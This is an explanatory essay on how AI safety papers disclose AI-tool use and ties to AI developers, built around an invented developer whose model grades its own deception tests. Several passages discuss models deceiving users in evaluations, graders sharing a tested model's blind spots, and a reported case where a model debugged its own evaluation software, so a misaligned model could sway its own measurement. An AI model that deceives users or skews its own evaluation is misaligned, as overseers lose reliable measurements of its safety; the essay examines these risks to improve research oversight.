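# Disclosing AI Assistance and AI Company Affiliations in Safety Research Papers

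## What authors declare and why it matters in AI safety papers

AI safety research studies the harms that AI systems can cause and ways to prevent them. Conferences and journals increasingly ask its authors to declare how they used AI tools to produce a paper and what ties they have to companies that build AI. Medical journals have asked authors about money for decades, while questions about AI tools followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

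A safety researcher at an AI company may use the company's model to study that same model, so a reader who knows only about the tool or only about the employer is missing information that bears on the result. In most other sciences, declarations of AI assistance and company affiliation have little to do with each other. A chemist may edit her prose with a chatbot and also hold a grant from a drug company, but readers don't need to know about one to interpret the other.

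### Safety papers, their authors and their outlets

AI safety research has no agreed definition. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly as technical and policy research, before or after a model's release, that identifies or reduces harms from AI or makes models safer and more reliable. Others count only technical work done before release. A typical paper might test whether a model deceives people, or try to work out why a model gave a certain answer by studying its internal calculations.

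AI safety researchers work at developers (the companies that build the AI systems, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI), at universities, at nonprofits such as the testing organisation METR, and at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Teams often include people from several of these groups, partly because developers hold data that the others need. Strauss and colleagues point out that only developers have the logs of what users ask, the reports of safety incidents, the data that shaped a model's behaviour and the results of internal tests. Outsiders usually need the company's cooperation to get any of this. Strauss and colleagues add that academic partnerships typically come with tight limits and give the company the right to approve publication.

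Much AI safety research is submitted to the large machine-learning conferences, which review papers in yearly rounds. Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* review papers on a rolling schedule, as NeurIPS (2026) notes in announcing its journal track. Authors also post papers on preprint servers, chiefly arXiv, where readers can find them before or without any review. Some safety writing appears only on forums. For example, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticised Anthropic's reporting of how often its newest model recognises that it is being tested. The byline gives a username and no employer.

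Developers also publish on their own websites. Some of the most important documents there are system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as technical reports on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys an AI system. In a September 2026 card, Anthropic reported its own tests of two new Claude models and said that METR's outside testing agreed with its assessment. Researchers can easily miss such publications when they count papers. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, and had to collect them from the company's site.

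### What the terms mean

An AI-use statement is a passage in a paper or submission form where the authors report how they used AI tools to produce the work. AI assistance covers any such use, from correcting grammar to running the experiments. An affiliation is the employer or institution listed beside an author's name. An industry tie is any link between an author and a company, including a job, funding, shares, consulting work, or free use of a model or computing power.

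Conflict of interest is harder to define. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* describes a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, may influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as the validity of research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses an older definition by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark, in which a person has a conflict when a relationship requires her to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and she has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than it would normally be. Because the interest only has to tend to have this effect, she may have a conflict and never act on it.

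The Davis and Stark version also helps to show where the conflict lies for company researchers. Wanting the employer's product to look safe is compatible with loyalty to the employer, but it conflicts with offering a research paper's readers a judgement they can rely on without having done the work themselves.

Bosten and Kleinberg hold that an academic who also has a company affiliation has a conflict of interest by definition. ICMJE allows that people may disagree about whether a given relationship is a conflict, and wants authors to disclose the relationship so that readers can decide. ICMJE's approach is easier to follow in practice because authors only have to report who pays them, not admit to bias.

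### An invented paper

Suppose that Brackwater, an imaginary developer, sells a model called Heron. Two Brackwater employees and a university professor measure how often Heron deceives its users. They write 600 requests that Heron cannot fulfil, such as booking a table through a system it can't access, and count how often it claims to have fulfilled them. Heron writes most of the code that runs the tests. A separate copy of Heron then marks each of the 600 answers as honest or deceptive. The team reports a deception rate of 3.3%.

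The title page of the finished paper shows three names, two with Brackwater beneath them and one with a university. In the acknowledgements the authors thank Brackwater for giving the professor free use of Heron during the study. In a competing-interests section at the end they report that the two employees own Brackwater shares and that the professor earned a consulting fee from the company last year, on another project. The AI-use statement reads:

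> We used Heron to write the software that ran our tests and to grade the answers. We did not use AI tools to form hypotheses or to interpret the results. Two of us read and tested all the code. We take responsibility for everything in this paper.

The disclosure follows the sample in the *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Authors list which tasks they did and did not give to AI tools, then explain how people checked the output. ICLR asks for this information both in the paper and on the submission form.

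The free access and the consulting fee are declared in different places because many publishers separate funding from interests. Once a paper is accepted, NeurIPS (2026), the largest machine-learning conference, asks the authors to declare support for the work itself, then financial relationships outside it over the previous 36 months. Authors need not repeat an organisation listed as their primary affiliation, so the competing-interests section of a NeurIPS paper may not mention the employees' jobs. The title page may also omit a tie to a company, because ICMJE (2026) tells authors to leave out affiliations that contributed nothing to the work. If the professor held a part-time post at Brackwater that had no bearing on the study, she would list it among her interests rather than under her name.

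Real papers put these declarations in different places. Strauss and colleagues thank three foundations in a footnote on the first page. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) put everything at the end of *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, where they state that the research had no specific grant, declare no competing interests, and list which author did the software, the formal analysis, the writing and so on. A list like that credits only people, so in the Brackwater paper it would name a human beside "software", and readers would learn only from the AI-use statement that Heron wrote most of the code.

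### Who sees a declaration, and when

In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. At ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, typically three reviewers assess each paper, an area chair weighs their reports and makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide. In double-blind review, the reviewers do not know the authors' names or employers, and the authors do not know the reviewers'. A desk rejection is when the organisers turn a paper away without full review because it breaks a rule, for example on length or anonymity.

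ACM FAccT (2026) tells authors to include the AI-use statement in the anonymous submission, to help reviewers judge what the authors themselves contributed. Acknowledgements, author contributions and competing interests must wait until the paper is accepted, since any of these could identify the authors. Authors risk desk rejection if they leave out AI use or include a competing-interests section before acceptance.

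| Declaration | Where authors make it | Who sees it before the decision | Who sees it after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | End of the paper; at some conferences also the submission form | Reviewers and organisers | All readers |
| Affiliation | Title page of the final version; authors' profiles on the submission site | Organisers, who use it to assign reviewers | All readers |
| Funding and acknowledgements | Final version | Nobody, as part of the paper | All readers |
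| Competing interests | Final version | Nobody, as part of the paper | All readers |

"Conflict" also has a second meaning here, which can confuse newcomers. NeurIPS requires authors to list their employers, close relationships and recent co-authors in their profiles on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. It calls these conflicts of interest and uses them to keep a paper away from the authors' colleagues and friends. Brackwater staff would not review the Heron paper, but its reviewers would learn nothing about Brackwater's part in it.

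Reviewers would know from the AI-use statement and the methods section that the team used Heron to grade Heron. But any university group can pay for access to a commercial model and do the same, so this would not tell reviewers that two of the authors work for the company that sells it. If the team had used an unreleased version of Heron, an honest AI-use statement might reveal the employer and break the anonymity rule. ICLR lists conflicts of interest and sponsorship among the topics for an optional ethics statement in the submission, but it also desk-rejects any paper that reveals who wrote it, so authors could presumably mention a tie only in general terms.

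Anonymous review does not always hide an author's employer. NeurIPS and ICLR both let authors post a preprint under their own names during review, and a reviewer who has seen it already knows where they work. NeurIPS only tells reviewers not to look for such preprints. For ICLR's 2027 conference, papers were due by September 16, 2026, reviews came out on October 29, and decisions are due on December 9, after which the organisers reveal who wrote each submission, including the rejected ones. A system card on a company's website does not go through these stages, and its readers know the employer from the start.

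### When the model under test is also the tool

Heron's role as grader could distort the Brackwater result without anyone intending it. Suppose 60 of the 600 answers were deceptive, a true rate of 10%. The grading copy of Heron labels all 540 honest answers correctly but catches only 20 of the deceptive ones, perhaps because the other 40 use evasive phrasings that Heron was never trained to treat as dishonest. The paper then reports 20 out of 600, or 3.3%. In general, the reported rate is *sd* + *f*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the true rate of deception, *s* is the share of deceptive answers that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags.

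If the professor labelled all 600 answers herself, without error, she would agree with the grader on 560 of them, about 93%, even though the grader missed two thirds of the deceptive answers. So it helps readers to know which model did the grading and how people checked it, and a paper that discloses only that it used AI assistance leaves out both.

In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a study of deception by AI models in software work, two people labelled 100 responses by hand so that the team could compare an AI judge with human opinion. Half the responses came from scenarios that tested whether a model would recognise that a task was impossible and still give a misleading answer, and the two people agreed on 92% of those. They agreed on 90% of the other half, which tested whether a model would help with someone else's deception. A third person settled the disagreements. The team also didn't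 tell the candidate judges which model had produced each response. This guards against a judge favouring a model by name, but not against a judge sharing the blind spots of the model it is judging.

Newer Claude models may be less prone to favouring work labelled as Claude's. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether Claude models score a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. The older Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, while for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is mildly reassuring, but the test did not address shared blind spots, and Anthropic sells the models it tested.

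The rest of the Brackwater set-up also has real counterparts. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate that same model, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own measurement this way. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes the admission and objects that the company left the problem unresolved. Another post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, raises the grading problem, noting that most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes only that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

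### Who did the work, who answers for it, who gains

A reader of the Brackwater paper may want to know who did the work, who is accountable for it, and who gains from the result. Each question needs a separate answer. The contribution list and the AI-use statement cover who did the work, and the author list shows who is accountable. To see who gains, the reader needs the affiliations, funding and competing interests.

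Authorship used to show both who did the work and who was accountable for it. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* identifies a substantial contribution and accountability for the work as the elements common to all definitions of an author, and ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* likewise ties credit to responsibility. AI tools separate contribution from accountability. Heron did a large share of the work, but ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* rules out a chatbot as an author because it cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy or integrity. If Heron's code silently discarded some of the deceptive answers, the three humans would have to answer for the error.

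The model also cannot declare an interest. *Authorship and AI tools*, a position statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), states that an AI tool cannot assert that it has or lacks a conflict because it is not a legal entity. *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*, from the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME), adds that chatbots have no affiliation independent of their developers. This is close to a technicality in a paper on heart disease, but in the Brackwater paper the grader's developer is the company whose product is being evaluated, and only the human authors, two of whom work there, can tell the reader this.

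The professor's position is less obvious than theirs. She has taken Brackwater's money and may want more access to its models. She may also have built a career on warning that AI systems deceive people, which would incline her towards a higher number. ICMJE counts intellectual beliefs and academic rivalry, as well as money, as possible conflicts. How far she can answer for the result depends on what the company let her see. For collaborations between academic and nonacademic institutions, ICMJE's 2026 revision recommends that at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and been able to take part in the analysis. If the professor read all 600 answers, her name is evidence that someone outside Brackwater checked them, but the title page doesn't show whether she did that or saw only a table of Heron's verdicts.

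## Arguments about when AI assistance should be declared

People give several reasons for requiring an AI-use statement, and different reasons apply to different uses of AI. For example, a good reason for declaring that a model ran the experiments may not apply when the model only corrected the grammar.

In a slightly altered version of the Brackwater paper, the reasons for declaring AI assistance lead to different conclusions. Suppose the professor's first language is not English, and she has Heron polish her paragraphs. Heron also proposes the hypothesis that it deceives users more often when they say they are in a hurry. Heron still writes the test code and grades the answers.

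### Reasons to declare AI use

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that a statement of AI use supports accountability by giving anyone who investigates a faulty paper a record to work from. Human authors answer for errors whether or not they declare AI use, but if Heron's code dropped some of the deceptive answers, an investigator who knew that Heron wrote the code would know where to look. The argument applies to AI use in code, grading and anything else that can put a wrong number in the paper. It applies weakly to polishing, although an AI edit can change what a sentence claims, and hardly at all to the hypothesis, which the experiment tests.

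Reproducibility is mainly a reason to declare Heron's grading. Another team would need to know its version and grading instructions, because a different model or prompt could produce a different deception rate. The case for declaring the code is less clear, since others can run published code without knowing who wrote it. Anyone can also test a hypothesis without knowing where it came from. For that reason, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) would let authors use AI to generate research questions and refine hypotheses without declaring it.

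That conclusion seems hasty for safety research. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, points out that the framing of a study can determine what counts as relevant evidence. If Heron suggests studying how it treats users who are in a hurry, the team may never study whether it lies about its own abilities. Knowing who chose the topic would help readers spot that gap.

Credit is a stronger reason to declare the hypothesis, because readers assume that the ideas in a paper belong to its authors, and the credit may be due to another researcher. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "provenance problem", in which a model inserts someone else's idea without attribution and the author doesn't notice. Credit gives less reason to declare polishing. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance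 should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) compares AI editing to the post office in a study that collects samples, which researchers depend on but don't acknowledge. The paper treats text that a model writes from scratch as a separate matter.

Some readers also want to know whether a text is the author's own testimony. The LessWrong post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that we read a published sentence as an assertion by someone who believes it for a reason, stakes some reputation on it and will answer questions about it. A person who posts a model's text may be unable to do any of this. A reply to the post gives two extreme examples. A 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture would keep its value if a model wrote it, because anyone can check it, while a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses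 would lose all its value.

Most of a safety paper falls somewhere between these. Other people can check a deception rate if they have the data, but they can't check a sentence like "we were surprised by how rarely Heron admitted failure". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) draws a similar line on his blog, writing anything that contains an opinion or the word "I" himself. He lets models write documentation for his code, but removes any explanation of why the code is designed as it is, because the model made that up. The same could happen in Heron's evaluation code, where a comment might explain why the program excludes certain answers by giving a reason nobody on the team ever had.

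In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, LessWrong's moderators cite an argument by TsviBT as their motive for requiring authors to label AI-written text, with exceptions for code and light edits. One safety researcher said he dictates his drafts, has a model tidy them and then edits the result. He objected that a label would signal to readers that they should skip work he fully stands behind. The moderators had no problem with his posts, but one added that people, including experienced members, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they really stand behind AI-edited text.

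### Where to draw the line

Glynn (2024), in *The case for universal artificial intelligence declaration*, argues that authors should declare all AI use, following the precedent of conflicts of interest. They would report what AI did and let readers decide whether it mattered, as they already do with financial ties. This takes the decision away from people with a motive to call their own use minor. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, similarly argues that the common exemption for copyediting is hard to enforce because authors decide for themselves whether it applies. But search engines and word processors now contain AI, so even a careful author would struggle to list every use.

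Resnik and Hosseini (2025) argue in *Disclosing artificial intelligence use in scientific research and publication* that disclosure should be mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when the author directly uses the tool for a specific purpose. It is substantial, in Mirończuk's summary, when it produces evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions, or directly shapes the text. Disclosure is optional for editing, finding references and brainstorming, and unnecessary for incidental uses such as phrase suggestions.

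Other schemes go by task and human control. One of them, GAIDeT, sorts the tasks that authors hand to a model and indicates how much human oversight each one needs. The thresholds give different answers for Heron's four jobs:

| Heron's job | Declare every use | Declare intentional and substantial use | Declare by task and human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing the professor's English | Yes | Optional | Yes, saying who checked that the meaning survived |
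| Writing the evaluation code | Yes | Yes | Yes, saying who reviewed and tested it |
| Proposing the hypothesis | Yes | Unclear | Yes, saying who chose it and why |
| Grading Heron's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, saying how many grades a person checked |

Resnik and Hosseini's threshold is hard to apply when an AI suggests a paper's hypothesis. They make disclosing AI use in brainstorming optional, but a hypothesis determines what the paper tests, so it looks a lot like content that affects the conclusions, which their threshold requires disclosing.

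Under all the schemes, authors should declare the grading, but a declaration can still leave out what is wrong with it. Suppose the grader were Kestrel, a sister model trained on much the same data as Heron. The authors could name Kestrel and report how they checked it, and a reader who had never heard of Kestrel wouldn't realise that one Brackwater model was grading another. A safety paper needs to name both models and state how they are related.

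Earp and colleagues favour a compromise in which every paper would include a declaration that its authors used no generative AI, used it only for copyediting, or used it substantively. Authors who used it substantively would describe how. If a model collected or analysed data, they would add detail to the methods section, including the prompts if readers can't evaluate the result without them. For the Brackwater paper, this would mean publishing Heron's grading instructions but not the professor's requests to fix her articles and prepositions.

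There is no generally agreed threshold for declaring AI assistance. In July 2026, the International Science Council (2026), which is working towards a global reporting standard, still listed the question of which uses to disclose as open. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), a study of journal editors in health professions education, advises authors, "When in doubt, disclose", but acknowledges that unclear thresholds make this harder than it sounds.

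### Why a declaration does not show understanding

Mirończuk argues that even if Brackwater's statement is complete and true, it doesn't show that the authors can justify their claims. The argument, published in October 2026, centres on "authorial warrant", a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the particular claims in her contribution. If she doesn't understand the reasons for a claim, her responsibility for it is only nominal. An AI-use statement records what the model did, which she can report accurately without understanding those reasons.

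Mirończuk doesn't object to delegation in itself, but distinguishes "routine" from "cognitive" delegation. Formatting and language editing are normally routine because they don't affect the substance of the researcher's judgement. Delegation becomes cognitive when the researcher uses the model's output to decide which claims, sources, methods or interpretations should count. The same task can be either. Asking a model for possible references is routine if the researcher then assesses each one, but she hands over part of her judgement if she relies on the model's list to settle which literature matters.

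On this view, an author may delegate cognitive work to a model if she evaluates the output in a way that suits the task, for example by testing code against reference data. She must be able to reconstruct the reasoning and defend it without treating the model's answer as sufficient justification, even if she couldn't have produced the result from scratch.

A reviewer might ask why the Brackwater paper counted an evasive answer as honest. Replying that Heron labelled it honest would fail Mirończuk's test. The professor would pass if she had read a good number of the answers and worked out a defensible rule for evasive phrasing, even if Heron then applied the rule. The AI-use statement could be identical in both cases.

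The argument seems right, though hardly anyone holds the position it opposes, and Mirończuk acknowledges that disclosure policies don't explicitly equate reporting with warrant. In practice, authors may fill in the form and think they have dealt with the matter. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* makes a similar criticism of GAIDeT, warning that a declaration alone can become an "as if ethics" that hides deeper questions.

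If a journal wants assurance about responsibility, Mirończuk proposes that authors confirm they followed sound practices, and suggests questioning them live, without AI help, as one way to test their understanding. Authors could lie in the confirmation too, as Mirończuk admits, and nobody has yet tested how well these proposals work. The disclosure statement is still needed, because reviewers can only ask about Heron's grading if they know that Heron did it.

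### Objections to requiring a statement

Hosseini and colleagues no longer support mandatory disclosure of AI writing assistance, partly because it can't be enforced. Software can't always detect AI-generated text, so compliance depends on authors' honesty. Earp and colleagues raise the same objection to a stricter proposal that would require authors to submit all their prompts and the model's outputs. A dishonest author would deny using AI, so only honest authors would have to assemble these records, which might run to hundreds or thousands of pages from several models.

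Supporters of a short declaration concede that it can't prevent lying, but they point out that conflict-of-interest rules can't either, and those rules still create a public record and a professional expectation. The comparison is a little generous to AI-use statements, because a private conversation with a chatbot is much less likely to surface than a consulting fee. The company that paid the fee has a record of it, which somebody may find years later.

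Hosseini and colleagues also worry that if an author declares language editing, reviewers may guess that English is her second language, and studies have reported bias against such authors. They would therefore reveal this information only after publication. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes nearly the opposite, with a full account for editors at submission and a statement to readers only in proportion to the risk that AI affected the science. The disagreement matters less when a safety paper declares that a model wrote code or graded answers, because that gives no hint of the author's first language.

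Exempting copyediting would protect the professor as well, but someone would have to define where copyediting ends. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require authors to disclose using AI to revise or edit a text but not to check its grammar, a distinction that authors may find hard to apply. Matsubara also describes authors who fear that reviewers may mark down a polished paper if it declares AI use, or may wonder why AI wasn't used if a paper reports an important result in awkward English.

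The fear of stigma has some basis, since experiments have found that readers rate the same work lower when they learn that AI helped with it. Earp and colleagues hope that putting a declaration in every paper will make declarations seem normal. The presence of a statement would then no longer count against anyone, but reviewers would still see which of the three options the authors had picked. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* asks editors to say more openly that they don't mean to punish disclosure. Doing so would take little effort and may help.

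A further objection is that disclosure statements will lose their meaning once everyone uses AI. Hosseini and colleagues expect writing tools to become so common that acknowledging them would be like acknowledging a word processor. This argument is persuasive for polishing text but much less so for grading. Even if every safety team used an AI grader, they would differ in which model they used and how many of its grades they checked, and those differences would affect their results. Widespread use does change what a statement should contain. When one system handles everything from the idea to the manuscript, as Mirończuk observes, a list of the stages that involved AI becomes less informative, and readers need to know where people exercised judgement.

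### Whether an AI could be an author

The ban on AI authors is based on responsibility, and Resnik and colleagues defend it by distinguishing causing harm from deserving blame for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage, but we might blame the parent, because the child can't yet make decisions based on moral principles. An AI agent that fabricates data is in much the same position. Resnik and colleagues add that authors must consent to publication, which they think only a moral agent can do. They accept that philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires, and leave open whether future systems might have it.

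The rule becomes harder to apply as models do more of the research. If Heron designed, ran and wrote up the whole study, and the two Brackwater employees only read and approved the result, the rule would exclude Heron, and the employees arguably couldn't be authors either because they contributed too little. Resnik and colleagues answer that people should be substantially involved from the start or, failing that, should add something of value, such as an audit of the data. In a safety paper, a human audit of the grades would be worth having anyway. In other fields, the extra work might do little except qualify someone for a byline, and Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that late involvement is "less than ideal".

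Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, would let philosophy journals publish excellent AI-written papers if a human sponsor vouches for them. They also doubt that publication requires an accountable author, since journals publish anonymous work and would not withdraw an accepted paper because its author had died. The dead-author example is weaker than it looks, because that author took responsibility for the paper when submitting it. Eva and colleagues would accept calling the AI a "generator" instead of an "author", so they disagree with Resnik and colleagues mainly over how much a human must do before putting their name on the work.

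Mirończuk's test suggests that the answer doesn't depend on how many hours a sponsor worked. A sponsor who could defend Heron's grading rule and explain its test code would have warrant for those claims, however little of the work she did, but reading the paper and finding it convincing would not be enough. Mirończuk applies the test to each claim separately, partly because in large human collaborations often nobody can answer for the whole paper. In a study that Heron ran alone, there may be claims that no human understands well enough to defend. Keeping Heron's name off the title page wouldn't solve that. Someone would have to work through those claims before signing the paper, or remove them.

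## The case for stating employment at an AI developer

A researcher who can defend every claim in her paper may still have a reason to want those claims to come out one way. If she works for a developer, the usual argument that she should say so has five premises:

1. Many of the choices that shape a paper's result do not appear in the finished paper.
2. Salary, shares and the need for the employer's approval give a developer's employee an interest in the result.
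3. Such interests sometimes shift those choices.
4. Readers have no other practical way to learn of the tie.
5. Readers who know of the tie can adjust how far they rely on the paper.

Nothing in the argument accuses company researchers of dishonesty, but each premise has its critics.

### Choices that readers cannot see

Victor Kumar's *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), an essay on industry funding in philosophy, notes that readers can't tell from a published study whether the researchers dropped inconvenient outliers, invented a hypothesis after seeing the results, or picked statistical criteria that suited them.

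The Brackwater team could have made a choice of this kind before the grading began. Suppose they wrote 900 requests and dropped 300 as unrealistic. The grader flagged 20 deceptive answers among the 600 they kept, which gives the published 3.3%, but it would have flagged 60 among the 300 they dropped. The rate over all 900 would have been 8.9%. The 300 requests may really have been unrealistic, but a reader can't judge that without knowing they existed.

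Brackwater's release would contain only the 600 requests that were kept, even though machine-learning researchers can argue that they, unlike people who run drug trials, are free to publish nearly everything, including the code, the requests and every answer. A plan published before the tests would also reveal the 300 requests that were dropped. Employment would matter less for a paper with such a plan, but it would still matter a little because somebody at Brackwater chose what to study.

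Some safety papers contain no experiments, only an argument that a safeguard is adequate or a risk is remote. An author with a tie to a company can give weak objections plenty of room, dismiss strong ones in a few sentences, or conclude more than a fair-minded author would. Kumar imagines a reader who finds an argument about AI sound but can't accept its conclusion because the author has a grant from Anthropic. That would be absurd, but readers can check the steps of an argument much more easily than they can notice a missing objection.

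### Whether a job creates an interest in the result

One paper rarely changes anyone's salary, and many safety researchers joined developers because they were worried about AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported deep alarm among the two companies' staff. Such employees have no obvious wish to flatter their employer's product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) also allows that employees' and leaders' values may lead companies to do more safety research than commercial incentives would suggest, but adds that companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise.

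These are fair points about motive, but a worried employee may still own shares, and she usually needs permission to publish. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the sort of employees the objection relies on, complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* quotes the same letter on companies' "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The need for approval is probably the strongest part of the second premise, because it can affect a paper whatever its author wants.

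### Whether interests change what gets written

The third premise is qualified by "sometimes", so it doesn't need much evidence. A sponsorship effect is the tendency of industry-funded studies to favour the funder more often than other studies do. The best evidence for it comes from medicine, and safety research at AI companies may differ. Scholars also disagree about the effects of industry involvement more generally. *What, Me Worry?* (2021) reports that researchers in science policy mostly find partnerships between industry and academics beneficial, while philosophers of science almost always find them corrosive. Both could be right, since a partnership can produce more research and also bias it.

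A company can bias research without changing any researcher's views. O'Connor and Callender, in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, point out that industry can fund research on the questions that suit it, such as the role of exercise in health rather than the role of soda. Kumar adds that the philosophers a company funds may be entirely sincere, but their work becomes more visible because the company funds them and not others. In such a case the third premise is false as worded, because no author's interest affected her choices. The conclusion still holds, because readers need to know who funded the work before they can suspect this kind of selection.

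At a developer, hiring and team budgets can have the same effect. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one, or 39%, were about better ways to train models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. None was about risks from interactions between AI systems, a topic that academics and nonprofits had begun to explore. The count is old and leaves out unpublished work. It is evidence that developers favor commercially convenient topics, which is a milder problem than distorted results.

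### Whether readers could find out anyway, and what they would do

Readers can sometimes find an author's employer themselves, so the fourth premise may underrate them. A search takes seconds for a well-known employee of a large developer. It works badly for a forum post under a username, and it can mislead when people change jobs, since a search today may turn up a university job taken after the study ended. Even when a search would work, one line from the author saves every reader from having to do it.

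The fifth premise is the most open to doubt. Suppose a reader thinks Heron is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. Suppose also that an independent team would report a low deception rate 90% of the time if Heron were honest and 30% of the time if it were deceptive, because tests miss some deception. After a low figure from the independent team, her confidence that Heron is honest should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If hidden choices by a Brackwater team would raise the two chances to 95% and 60%, the same figure from Brackwater should raise her confidence only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.6), or about 61%.

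A high figure from Brackwater should leave a reader 89% confident that Heron is deceptive, slightly more than the 88% she should have if the independent team reported the same figure. A company's bad news about its own product deserves more credence than its good news, but a reader can only make that distinction if she knows whose product it is.

However, she has to guess the 95% and the 60%. If she dismisses the paper on seeing the word "Brackwater", she stays at 50%, which is further from the right answer than some careless readers would get. Experiments are needed to find out whether people adjust sensibly. But she also has to guess if the tie is hidden, and she will probably treat the paper as independent and arrive at 75%.

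### The open letter to philosophy journals

Philosophers argued over many of these points in July 2026, after Cailin O'Connor of UC Irvine and Craig Callender of UC San Diego, both philosophers of science, circulated an open letter to philosophy journals. About 170 people had signed it by the time the pair's guest post appeared. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor as seeing "much, much more connection" between philosophers and AI companies in the previous five years.

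The letter, which Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* excerpts, asks every philosophy journal to make authors disclose potential conflicts that would reasonably appear to relate to their research. Financial ties include employment, consulting, grants and investments. The non-financial list is longer and more contentious:

- current or former professional affiliations
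- unpaid writing or consulting
- free access to data or models
- close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies

The letter also calls for adding disclosures to published work. Some journals would have little to change. Philosophy of Science's *Publishing ethics*, for example, already requires a competing-interest declaration from all authors.

Kumar, who is enthusiastic about AI but takes no money from AI companies, accepts the core of the proposal. He thinks the clause on personal relationships is too broad, and that retroactive disclosure holds authors to a norm that didn't apply when they submitted. An author who failed to disclose might deserve a correction instead of a retraction. His main objection is that the letter focuses on the smaller bias. He argues that most work in AI ethics is already critical of AI, so a few industry-funded enthusiasts "hardly skew the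 literature".

Callender answered in the comments on the guest post that a minority can do great damage. Public and nonprofit money paid for most of the research that linked tobacco to lung cancer, and the industry's strategy worked anyway. A handful of people, including the physicist Fred Singer, had a massive effect on climate change denial, and companies have used industry-funded reports in Congress and the media. Kumar replied that he had been answering the narrower charge that industry is flooding the field. He added that professional incentives distort philosophy more, in the opposite direction, and called the demand for disclosure "correct but misleading".

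Callender has the better argument on the narrow point. If a regulator relies on one paper, it hardly matters how many other papers disagree. Kumar's point about incentives is a reason to ask for more disclosure. He partly accepts this, since he wants the same rule for foundation grants, and his own essay ends by naming one from the John Templeton Foundation.

Kumar also worries about what might follow disclosure. O'Connor and Callender described it as a first step, "though likely not the last", and mentioned journals that refuse tobacco-funded papers. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, asked whether they had something similar in mind for AI. Callender replied that they were "just advocating for transparency, not disassociation", although he thinks disassociation is right in special cases such as tobacco. He also pointed to intermediate measures, such as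 the University of California's special review for anyone who accepts tobacco money. Kumar then asked whether Callender thought big AI was less harmful than big tobacco and, if not, why he would stop at transparency. Nobody in the thread answered, but it's a reasonable question to ask anyone who uses the tobacco comparison.

### How much an author should have to report

Patrick Lin, another philosopher with industry ties, signed the letter but worried about the paperwork. The US National Science Foundation already asks applicants to enter each collaboration and affiliation separately. Lin asked whether a paid trip to an AI conference would count, and said he could probably never work out who had sponsored all his trips over 20 years. He also wondered where disclosure would stop, since political and religious commitments can bias people too.

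O'Connor replied that a burden on authors is no reason to leave industry influence hidden, and that typical policies cover travel gifts. She thinks industry differs from politics and religion because companies often get involved in academia to protect a dangerous product. Lin disputed the last two points, noting that neither *Science* nor *Nature* mentions travel in its policy, and that *Science* does ask about personal beliefs where they are relevant. Medical ethicists have also debated whether beliefs count as conflicts of interest, and *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) argues that they do not.

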